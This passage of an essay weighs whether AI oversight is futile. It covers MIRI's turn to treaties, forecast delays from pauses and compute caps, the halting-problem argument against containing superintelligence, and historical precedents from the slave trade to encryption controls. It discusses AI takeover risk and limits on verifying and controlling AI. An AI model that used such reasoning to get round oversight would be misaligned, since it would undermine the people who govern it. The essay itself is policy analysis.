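The scale suits efforts that build on one another. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and seven measures each double the odds. The first adds only one percentage point, while the seventh raises the chance from 39% to 56%. Someone who judged the first measure alone would have called it futile, but leaving out it or any of the other six would lower the final chance by 17 points.

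However, log odds are a poor guide to whether a single measure is worth the effort, because a full bit can add very little to the chance of survival when that chance is tiny to begin with. The measure in the top row of the table adds a full bit and raises the chance of survival by one in ten thousand. The gain stays that small unless the other measures follow, and Yudkowsky warned his readers not to expect them.

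### Playing to your outs

For the sake of argument, landfish accepted that humanity was very likely doomed and that raising the log odds was the right aim, but disliked the slogan and offered another from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. A good player works out which unlikely draws, known as "outs", could still win the game, and prepares for one of them. In AI, that could mean searching for alignment methods that others have missed, or for policies that buy time. Landfish described this as the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but in a different mood.

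Several commenters thought the change of mood had a drawback. A card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. People who play only to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed, for example with a desperate stunt that discredits everyone who wants caution. Yudkowsky had given a related warning against assuming that a long shot will work because otherwise everybody dies anyway. If those warnings are right, they are a reason to prefer fairly dull forms of oversight, such as audits and chip registers, which could be useful under many plans.

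Readers reacted differently to the original post. Landfish found it "demotivating and depressing", and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant predictions that every plan would fail. Another reader felt pushed in a good direction by the two posts together. A third defended dignity as a practical way to compare plans, since a person can often tell which of two is more dignified even when both seem hopeless. These are a few self-selected people on one forum, so experiments are better evidence of what fatalistic messages do.

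### How MIRI turned from alignment to treaties

MIRI has changed course several times. According to its strategy update from early 2024, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In December 2020 it announced that the research push it had begun three years earlier had "largely failed". In 2023 it made policy its main concern, with the goal of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it made this change because its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments.

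The first of those changes makes a halt more valuable. If researchers have an 80% chance of solving alignment in time, even a perfect halt could add at most 20 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, but if they have a 1% chance, it could add up to 99. A defender of MIRI's strategy wrote in the comments that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

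But despair about alignment doesn't make a halt more likely, and MIRI relied on evidence about politics to judge whether one was possible. Its staff had long put most of their hope in alignment because the difficulties of an international agreement seemed obvious. In 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME for a worldwide moratorium, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doomsday. MIRI's leaders hadn't expected this much interest. They had judged an agreement infeasible based on a guess about how the public and politicians would react, and about a year of actual reactions changed their minds.

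MIRI's leaders remained gloomy. The update says that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan they know of seems less likely still. Comparing the plans' chances is the right approach for people deciding where to work, though some disputed MIRI's conclusion. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, argued in a footnote that MIRI could contribute more in the longer run through research, including technical work on safety standards. A reader objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, too few for their failures to show that the problem is hopeless.

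A forecast from MIRI's staff also helps test the claim that oversight comes too late. In autumn 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll about when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. The median answer was nine years. On that forecast, a treaty negotiated over the following five years would arrive four years before AGI. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the margin is probably smaller now. Still, whether oversight comes too late depends on when the measure takes effect and when the danger arrives, so people who make the claim should give both dates.

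### Whether anything short of a global halt is worth having

Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, writes that MIRI's objective is to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that "nothing less than this" will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the case to a wider public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. On this view, everyone remains at risk if a rule leaves out even one capable developer.

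MIRI still sees value in smaller measures. If governments won't agree to a moratorium, MIRI would have them build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide they must. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, but still supports Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access.

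These positions are consistent because a small measure can make a large one more likely. Suppose only a global halt would save humanity, it would certainly work, and governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to one. A law then requires developers to report serious incidents, the reports alarm the public, and the chance of a halt rises to 7%. The law has added two percentage points to the chance of survival without stopping any training runs. A critic might answer that the law would reassure people and lower the chance of a halt to 4%. Both effects are possible, and nobody has good evidence about the size of either.

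One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI down, comes close to calling regulation futile but thinks some forms of it would be useful. The commenter puts the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the major labs keep advancing roughly as they have, and writes that merely regulating their research "fails to lower extinction risk much". The commenter still wants restrictions on publishing AI research, because any delay leaves more time for some miracle.

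Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a habit behind many such arguments, which is to treat any non-zero force as if it were unlimited. Companies and armies feel pressure to build AI, for example, so people assume that the pressure will overcome any obstacle. But a cyclist riding into a headwind still gets home, and how late depends on the strength of the wind. The strength of the forces also matters for AI oversight, and forecasters have tried to estimate it.

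### What a six-week delay buys

The measure with the smallest estimated effect is Anthropic's six-week training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training on an enormous amount of data, from November to January so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

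The estimate by Lifland's group, that dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, doesn't contradict this. Amodei was describing what Anthropic gives up relative to its competitors, and that sacrifice can be large even if the delay Lifland described is short.

The date barely moves because Anthropic's other research continued. Larsen and Dean (2026) state in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that to slow AI down, a measure must reduce an input to its development, such as chips or labour, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use the same chips for the later stages of their training. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which does reduce the labour going into development.

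The estimate doesn't show that the delay was futile for the purposes Amodei gave. Six weeks of work could make the weights harder to steal, or the model better aligned, even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they would have without the delay.

Even for someone who cares only about the date, a delay of two or three days may be worth having. Suppose each year of delay lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Two and a half days would then lower it by about 0.007 of a point, or one chance in 15,000. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected saving of more than 500,000 lives. The rate is invented, and a few extra days may not do a proportionate amount of good. But anyone who thinks extinction is likely should hesitate to dismiss even a delay this short.

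The same group estimates that other measures would do much better. One is Amodei's proposal that developers wait before using a new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests two versions of the wait in the AI Futures Project's model. Larsen and Dean propose a stronger measure, a 15% cap on the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable.

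| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
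| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

A restriction's length matters less than what it restricts. A two-week wait before every new model delays AI much more than a single six-week wait, because it repeatedly slows the process in which each model helps build the next. Even the 60-day wait has a limited effect, since researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

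Under the cap, a company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. A 15% cap would cut that by about three quarters and free the difference for customers and safety work. They admit that the line between capabilities and safety research is hard to draw. They also call the year this would gain "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

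All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't independently confirm one another. If the group is wrong about how much AI speeds up AI research, most of the figures will be wrong too. But a sceptic who cites the two or three days as proof that slowing down is futile also has to account for the other rows, including the same forecasters' view that a stronger rule would gain a year.

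### A plan to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the group published a much larger proposal. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the proposal's scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction". The ten-year delay is therefore a goal, and shouldn't be compared with the estimates in the table as if it were the modelled effect of a law.

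The main proposal, Plan A, is a verified deal between the United States and China. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists its four principles:

- **Buy time.** The deal prohibits rapid, automated AI research, so that progress continues at a more historical pace.
- **Publish the research.** Frontier training centres disclose their methods, which helps safety researchers and makes cheating easier to spot.
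- **Spread the technology.** Several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so no project gets an overwhelming lead.
- **Make progress reversible.** If the deal breaks down, chips built under it are destroyed, for example by kill switches that the rival controls.

*A short summary of AI 2040* gives two reasons for doubting a complete and permanent pause. It argues that such a pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. It also argues that the longer the pause lasted, the greater the risk that somebody would build superintelligence in secret. These reasons don't make a pause futile, but they are reasons to use the time well, which in Plan A means letting alignment research get ahead of capabilities.

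The most serious objection in the AI Futures Project's comment thread is that, if researchers keep publishing, one of them may find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and limits on giant data centres would then offer no protection. The commenter proposed letting American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories while keeping the results from everyone else. Another participant replied that each government could then secretly run the new algorithm itself. Defenders of Plan A said it does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

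This dispute doesn't have a clear winner. Plan A would fail if a cheap method of building superintelligence arrived before alignment research was ready. If that happened in 2033, the plan would still have gained three years over its own baseline of 2030.

### The halting problem

One version of the argument is that controlling a superintelligence is mathematically impossible, which seems to need no forecast. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, makes this case. It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

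The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker, which always says correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program *P* that does no harm while it runs, and write a new program *Q* that runs *P* and then, if *P* ever stops, does something harmful.
3. *Q* does harm if *P* stops, and does none if *P* runs for ever.
4. So the checker's verdict on *Q* reveals whether *P* stops.
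5. Turing showed that no program can do this for every *P*, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it applies to far more than superintelligence. If "does something harmful" is replaced with "deletes a file", the same steps show that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever delete a file. The theorem rules out a single test that gives the right answer for all programs, but it leaves open whether somebody can check a particular one. Engineers can still be certain that a particular program never deletes a file, for instance because it contains no instruction that could.

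A checker can also avoid the problem by leaving some cases undecided. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its core, but first runs a verifier that rejects any program it can't show will finish, so it also rejects some harmless ones. A regulator could similarly forbid developers to run a system unless they had shown it was safe. This would also block some safe systems.

AI systems might be very hard to verify. A large model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and nobody knows how to define "harm" precisely enough for a mathematical proof. Checking a real superintelligence might therefore be impossible in practice, but the halting problem doesn't establish that. Most oversight doesn't aim for proof, and an audit that catches only half of all dangerous models still has an effect.

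Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has collected many such limits and argues that nobody has shown superintelligence to be controllable. One of his examples is the order "Disobey!", which an AI can't obey without disobeying. This shows that no AI can carry out every possible order, but neither can any soldier, and armies control their soldiers fairly well. Yampolskiy's stronger point is that developers should have to show they could control a superintelligence. If they can't, that is a reason to stop them from building one, and a government can limit how many chips they use without predicting what the finished system would do.

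## Past predictions of futility that proved wrong

Apart from the halting-problem proof, the futility arguments about AI are forecasts, and people have made similar forecasts about earlier attempts to restrain a trade or a technology. They said that rivals would take over the slave trade, that nobody could police a nuclear test ban, that one country's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals would achieve nothing, and that somebody would clone a human being regardless of the law. These cases were picked because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail, but they can show which premises were wrong. Several of those premises resemble ones in the debate about AI.

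### Would other countries take over the slave trade?

On 2 April 1792 the House of Commons debated William Wilberforce's motion to abolish the British slave trade. Robert Jenkinson, an MP and later prime minister as Lord Liverpool, opposed it. According to the printed record, *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade* (1792), he said that abolition "would be only the transfer of it into the hands of those countries" that kept trading. He had some evidence for this. In the five years since the British campaign began, Spain had offered a bounty on imported slaves, France had kept one, and Dutch agents had come to England to negotiate with people in the trade.

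Jenkinson also made a perversity claim, much like the one about careless Chinese AI developers. He said a little over 3% of the people carried on British ships died at sea, compared with nearly 10% on French ships, so moving the trade to France would kill more people. But a footnote in the record gives different figures for the previous year, when British ships carried 22,600 people to Britain's own islands and more than 2,300 of them, about 10%, died on the way. On those figures, the British traders were no more careful than the French.

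William Pitt, the prime minister, called the argument that other countries would continue the slave trade anyway "as pernicious as it is futile". If every nation waited until "the concurrence of all the world shall have been obtained", he said, nobody would ever stop. He argued that the French and Dutch could make the same excuse with better reason, because Britain was more deeply involved than anyone and had spent years investigating the trade. If Parliament studied the evidence and then let the trade continue, other governments would take that as proof that it was defensible. Pitt thought Britain should stop even if nobody followed, but he also made the factual claim that whether other countries persisted depended on Britain.

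Denmark's government decided that year to end its own slave trade, partly because it expected Britain and France to abolish theirs soon and then put pressure on smaller countries.

The Commons voted to end the slave trade by 1796, but it continued, and opponents of abolition made the same forecasts again in 1806. According to Hansard, Lord Castlereagh told MPs that other nations "would certainly take up the trade as a source of wealth", and named France, Spain and Portugal. In the version of his speech in African Business' *Slavery* (2011), he also predicted that smugglers would keep Britain's colonies as well supplied as before. Lord Grenville, by then prime minister, gave the Lords a more practical answer than Pitt's. Hansard reports him saying that no state could take up the trade without Britain's permission, because the British navy controlled the Atlantic.

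Charles James Fox warned MPs that the slave trade's defenders had changed their argument. Liverpool's merchants had said that each earlier regulation, such as a minimum space for each captive on board, would destroy the trade. Fox said the same people would now say that the regulations had already abolished it, so MPs needn't do anything more.

Parliament banned the trade in 1807. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database of slaving voyages, estimates how many people ships of each flag took from Africa:

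| Period | All flags | British | Portuguese and Brazilian | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1800 | 2,008,670 | 748,612 | 673,167 | 6,415 | 433,061 |
| 1801–1825 | 1,876,992 | 283,959 | 1,160,601 | 168,087 | 135,815 |
| 1826–1850 | 1,770,978 | 0 | 1,299,969 | 400,728 | 68,074 |
| 1851–1866 | 225,609 | 0 | 9,309 | 215,824 | 0 |

For about forty years, Castlereagh's main prediction looks largely right. Between the first period and the third, British ships went from carrying 750,000 captives to carrying none, while Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships together carried about a million more than before. The total fell by only 12%, and only because French, American, Dutch and Danish traders also carried fewer people.

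However, the table doesn't show what would have happened without the ban. World demand for sugar was rising, so Brazil and Cuba would probably have bought more slaves anyway, and British ships would have carried some of them. The ban may therefore have prevented more than the small fall suggests. The smuggling forecast was less accurate. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after the ban, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Part of that fall came after Britain freed its slaves in the 1830s, but it is hard to reconcile with the forecast that smuggling would keep the colonies as well supplied as before.

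Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading. Slavers evaded the early treaties by switching flags, and imports to Brazil and Cuba rose above their earlier levels, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research on the naval patrols by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At their peak, the patrols took up over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly. The big drop came after Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed a law against the trade in 1850. Britain had helped bring about that law through an Act of 1845 that allowed its navy to seize Brazilian slave ships.

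Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the slave trade. Some historians have argued that industrial capitalism would have ended it anyway, but the legal scholar Jenny Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, says the best evidence is that people ended it deliberately.

Whether the opponents of 1792 and 1806 were wrong depends on the measure and the time span. The British ban on its own was close to futile as a way to reduce the number of people taken from Africa by 1830. But it was an essential first step in a campaign, because Britain could hardly have seized Brazilian slave ships while sending out its own. Castlereagh had said that abolition would fail without a concert of European powers. He became foreign secretary in 1812 and spent the next decade trying to create one, in a government that Jenkinson led.

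The opponents were right that Britain would pay heavily. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the effort cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, mostly in lost business, and that about 5,000 British people died. The navy, diplomacy and courts together cost only 0.05% of national income a year.

### Could anyone police a nuclear test ban?

When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, the physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, argued that nobody could enforce one. He compared it to Prohibition and expected cheaters to evade it as bootleggers had. His colleague Albert Latter worked out how a country could disguise a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The explosion would push less hard on the surrounding rock and so send out a weaker seismic signal. Latter calculated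 that a big enough cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300, making a 30-kiloton explosion look like a tenth of a kiloton. When American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, they measured a reduction by a factor of about 70.

By then the negotiators had avoided the problem. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could easily detect them, but not underground. China's government called the treaty a fraud and refused to sign it, and France also refused. But France stopped testing above ground in 1974 and China in 1980, and no country is known to have done so since.

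The treaty succeeded in reducing fallout but did almost nothing to slow the arms race. Countries have carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. Roughly 1,500 of them were underground, and most of those took place after 1963.

Teller's objection has also weakened with time. A 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but the network of some 300 monitoring stations built for it detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton, and the five that followed. A country might still hide a very small test in an underground cavity, but that would be of limited use for developing large weapons.

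President Kennedy made the best-known forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons in March 1963, when he said that "unless we are successful" in stopping it, there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. He was arguing for restraint by estimating what would happen without it, though people often cite the forecast as a prediction that failed. There were four nuclear powers when he spoke and there are nine now. If his estimate was about right, efforts to stop the spread had a very large effect, but he may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

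In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so between 22 and 29 of those programmes did not produce a lasting arsenal. Garrison Lovely cites this record against Mechanize.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is only part of the reason that just nine states have nuclear weapons. American protection made a bomb less necessary for West Germany and Japan, and some governments gave up because of the cost. Inspectors missed a secret programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s while it was a member of the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A sceptic who said that inspections would never catch every cheat was right, but more states would probably have nuclear weapons if that had made the treaty futile.

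### Would limits on CFCs achieve anything?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. When American regulators proposed further limits in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist them. The Alliance argued that America couldn't protect the ozone layer alone, because other countries would go on making CFCs. It also argued that CFCs had no good substitute in many of their uses.

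The argument that acting alone was futile had some merit. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years after 1974, as manufacturers stopped using them in spray cans. By 1987, growth in other uses and other countries had brought production back to roughly its old peak. The early bans had lowered output for about a decade but hadn't solved the problem.

The argument about substitutes was much weaker, because the lack of regulation was part of the reason they didn't exist. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, since nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal and cheap. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market.

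In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also dealt with replaceability by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country that stayed out to take over the business would have lost most of its customers. Poorer countries got an extra ten years, and later a fund to help them switch.

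As late as March 1988, DuPont's chairman wrote to three American senators that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would stop making them. Electronics firms, which had relied on one CFC to clean circuit boards, found they could use water or a solvent made from orange peel instead, or skip the cleaning.

World production of CFCs was about a million tonnes a year when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By 2010 it was close to zero, apart from a few exempt uses such as asthma inhalers. The original treaty would not have achieved this, because it only halved production. Governments replaced that target with a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought the deadline forward in 1992. A critic who dismissed the 1987 treaty because its limits were too weak would have underestimated its effect, since it gave governments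 a way to tighten those limits as the evidence grew and substitutes became available.

There was cheating here too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists could detect the cheating because CFCs stay in the air for decades and anyone with the right instruments can measure them, whereas a developer that breaks a limit on AI research leaves no such trace.

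DuPont probably expected to profit from the new rules, because it was better placed than its rivals to sell the more expensive substitutes. That resembles the complaint that big AI companies want regulation for their own benefit. The benefit to DuPont made the treaty easier to pass and did not stop it from working.

### Did rules stop human cloning?

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, governments rushed to ban the cloning of people. The Princeton biologist Lee Silver argued in his book *Remaking Eden* that the global market would supply cloning whether or not governments approved. In January 1998 a Chicago physicist, Richard Seed, said he would clone a human and move to Mexico if Congress tried to stop him.

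Nearly thirty years later, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person, but it isn't clear that the bans prevented it. Congress never passed one, although several states did and the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over any attempt. Nobody has produced a cloned child in the many countries without a ban, either.

Weak demand is a large part of why people have not been cloned. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, so anyone who tried the same method on people could expect many miscarriages and sick babies. Infertile couples already had other treatments, and few people want a genetic copy of themselves badly enough to take that risk. The bans and the disgrace of breaking them probably also helped by keeping respected laboratories away, which kept the technique from improving. A Chinese laboratory cloned monkeys in 2018, but the success rate was still very low.

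The pause in recombinant DNA research is better evidence about restraint where demand is strong. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because the experiments might create a dangerous microbe. Biologists badly wanted to do this work, and companies soon made a lot of money from it. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin two years later. Yet the pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety precautions. The American government turned these into rules for the research it funded.

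No prominent critic seems to have predicted that biologists would ignore the pause, so this isn't a failed prediction of futility. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, worried instead that the guidelines would become clumsy law. The pause was short, covered only some experiments, and applied to a small field in which most people depended on public grants. It is evidence that researchers can stop valuable work for seven months while they settle on precautions, much like the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter on AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could stop for ten years.

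### Two collections of technologies that people held back

Maas has gathered a much longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. It includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet version of the internet, and Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that governments built far better than the ones they didn't. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

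One objection is that many of these technologies failed because they were expensive, impractical or not very useful. Nuclear aircraft were dangerous and costly, and it's hard to think of a military use for Teller's bomb. Electric cars may have lost out in the early twentieth century because their batteries were poor, which is a simpler explanation than Maas's suggestion that buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and electric cars became competitive only towards the end of that period. Batteries would have improved sooner if more people had bought the cars, but that doesn't make electric cars an example of deliberate restraint.

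Other entries didn't involve restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. The case of mechanised sawmills is more relevant to oversight. Inventors in England apparently left them alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas concedes that some actors gave up a technology because they thought it wouldn't work or would cost too much. In a few cases, he thinks the real reason was concern about risk, a treaty or public pressure, and only those cases count against a futility claim. Someone would have to separate them from the rest before using the list's length as evidence.

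The research group AI Impacts tried to deal with this problem from the start. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks only for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

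- **Geoengineering.** Reflecting a little sunlight back into space might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in avoided warming and cost about a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Safety regulation has made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether.
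- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran such a trial until regulators had already approved several vaccines.

These decisions are evidence that rules and social disapproval can stop people from doing something valuable, which people who argue futility often deny. For nuclear power, the effect grew over time because companies built fewer plants and so learned less about how to build them cheaply, which kept nuclear power expensive. The decisions were not obviously good, and AI Impacts thinks some of them were bad.

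AI Impacts says its main doubt is that it isn't clear who could have collected the money. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no single company or country loses trillions by forgoing geoengineering. The amount anyone actually gave up may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. A company can, however, charge for access to an AI model. AI Impacts expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, and the leading developers' revenues since then support this. Restraint would therefore probably be harder for AI than these cases suggest.

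### What the successes have in common

In the cases where a rule or treaty clearly mattered, at least some of the same conditions were present:

| Case | Who had to comply | What outsiders could see | Substitute | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Many shipowners, but only a few importing countries by 1850 | Ships at sea, often under false flags | None that most planters would accept | Denmark, then Britain |
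| Above-ground nuclear tests | Five states | Flashes and fallout | Underground tests | The United States, which halted its own two months before the treaty |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | A few dozen states | Large plants, though inspectors missed some | Protection by an ally | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| CFCs | A few dozen producers | Gases in the air | New chemicals and cleaning methods | The United States and a few others, with spray cans |

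AI has few suppliers, at least at the frontier, which makes oversight easier, but visibility is a weaker point. Outsiders can find a large data centre, but AI Impacts points out that they may struggle to tell whether it is training an AI or updating a search engine.

The lack of a substitute is the most worrying difference. Governments gave up above-ground nuclear tests and CFCs fairly quickly because they could get most of what they wanted in another way. The slave trade had no substitute that planters would accept, and ending it took sixty years, a large part of the world's strongest navy and a good deal of coercion. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would be more like ending the slave trade. Requiring developers to test their models is more like limiting CFCs, because a tested model can do nearly everything an untested one can.

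None of these efforts began with everyone's agreement, so Pitt was right on that point, but Jenkinson was also right that one country's example wasn't enough. Britain's ban mostly moved the slave trade to ships under other flags until Britain found ways to make other countries stop. The American ban on CFC spray cans lost much of its effect until the Montreal Protocol gave other countries a reason to join.

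## Past predictions of futility that came true

Critics were largely right that the United States couldn't stop strong encryption from spreading, Britain couldn't keep its textile workers and machines at home, and record companies couldn't stop people from sharing music online. America's ban on alcohol is the usual example of a futile law, although it probably reduced drinking for years. Like the successes, these cases aren't a representative sample, but they show what made control difficult and how much each policy achieved before it failed.

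### America's controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments were almost the only ones with the best methods until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages over an open network. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt their email.

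American intelligence agencies, which depended on reading foreign messages, wanted to slow this down. The law classed encryption products as munitions, so companies generally needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. Ordinary software could avoid the strictest rules if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) reports that an MIT student found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years.

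The export rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a printed book containing encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years because foreigners had obtained PGP, although people had uploaded it only to American sites.

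The export rules didn't restrict the encryption Americans used at home, so in April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the chip would go into telephones and encrypt calls with a strong, secret method. Each chip would have its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the call. Nobody would have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many Clipper phones that the chip would become the standard.

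In 1994, Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to when many others were on sale. Zimmermann made a broader prediction to Congress two years later, saying that cheap computers, modems and digital phones would all use encryption and that trying to stop this was "like trying to legislate the tides and the weather".

Clipper failed quickly. Two of the 320 public comments the government received were favourable. In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part of the chip that gave police access while still using its encryption. The administration then offered to let companies export stronger encryption products if approved outside organisations held copies of the keys, but industry and privacy groups rejected that too.

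The export controls lasted longer. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and his administration allowed exports with 56-bit keys in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that it would lift nearly all export limits on retail encryption products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) dates the new rules to 14 January 2000. The government still reviewed products before they were sold abroad and could block sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

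By then Zimmermann's prediction had largely come true. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 about 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. A lobby group that opposed the controls paid for part of the survey, but others could easily check the list of products. The paper also quotes a government advisory committee on the German company Brokat, which started by selling banks stronger encryption than American browsers could offer them and went on to win half of Europe's internet banking market.

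### What the encryption controls delayed

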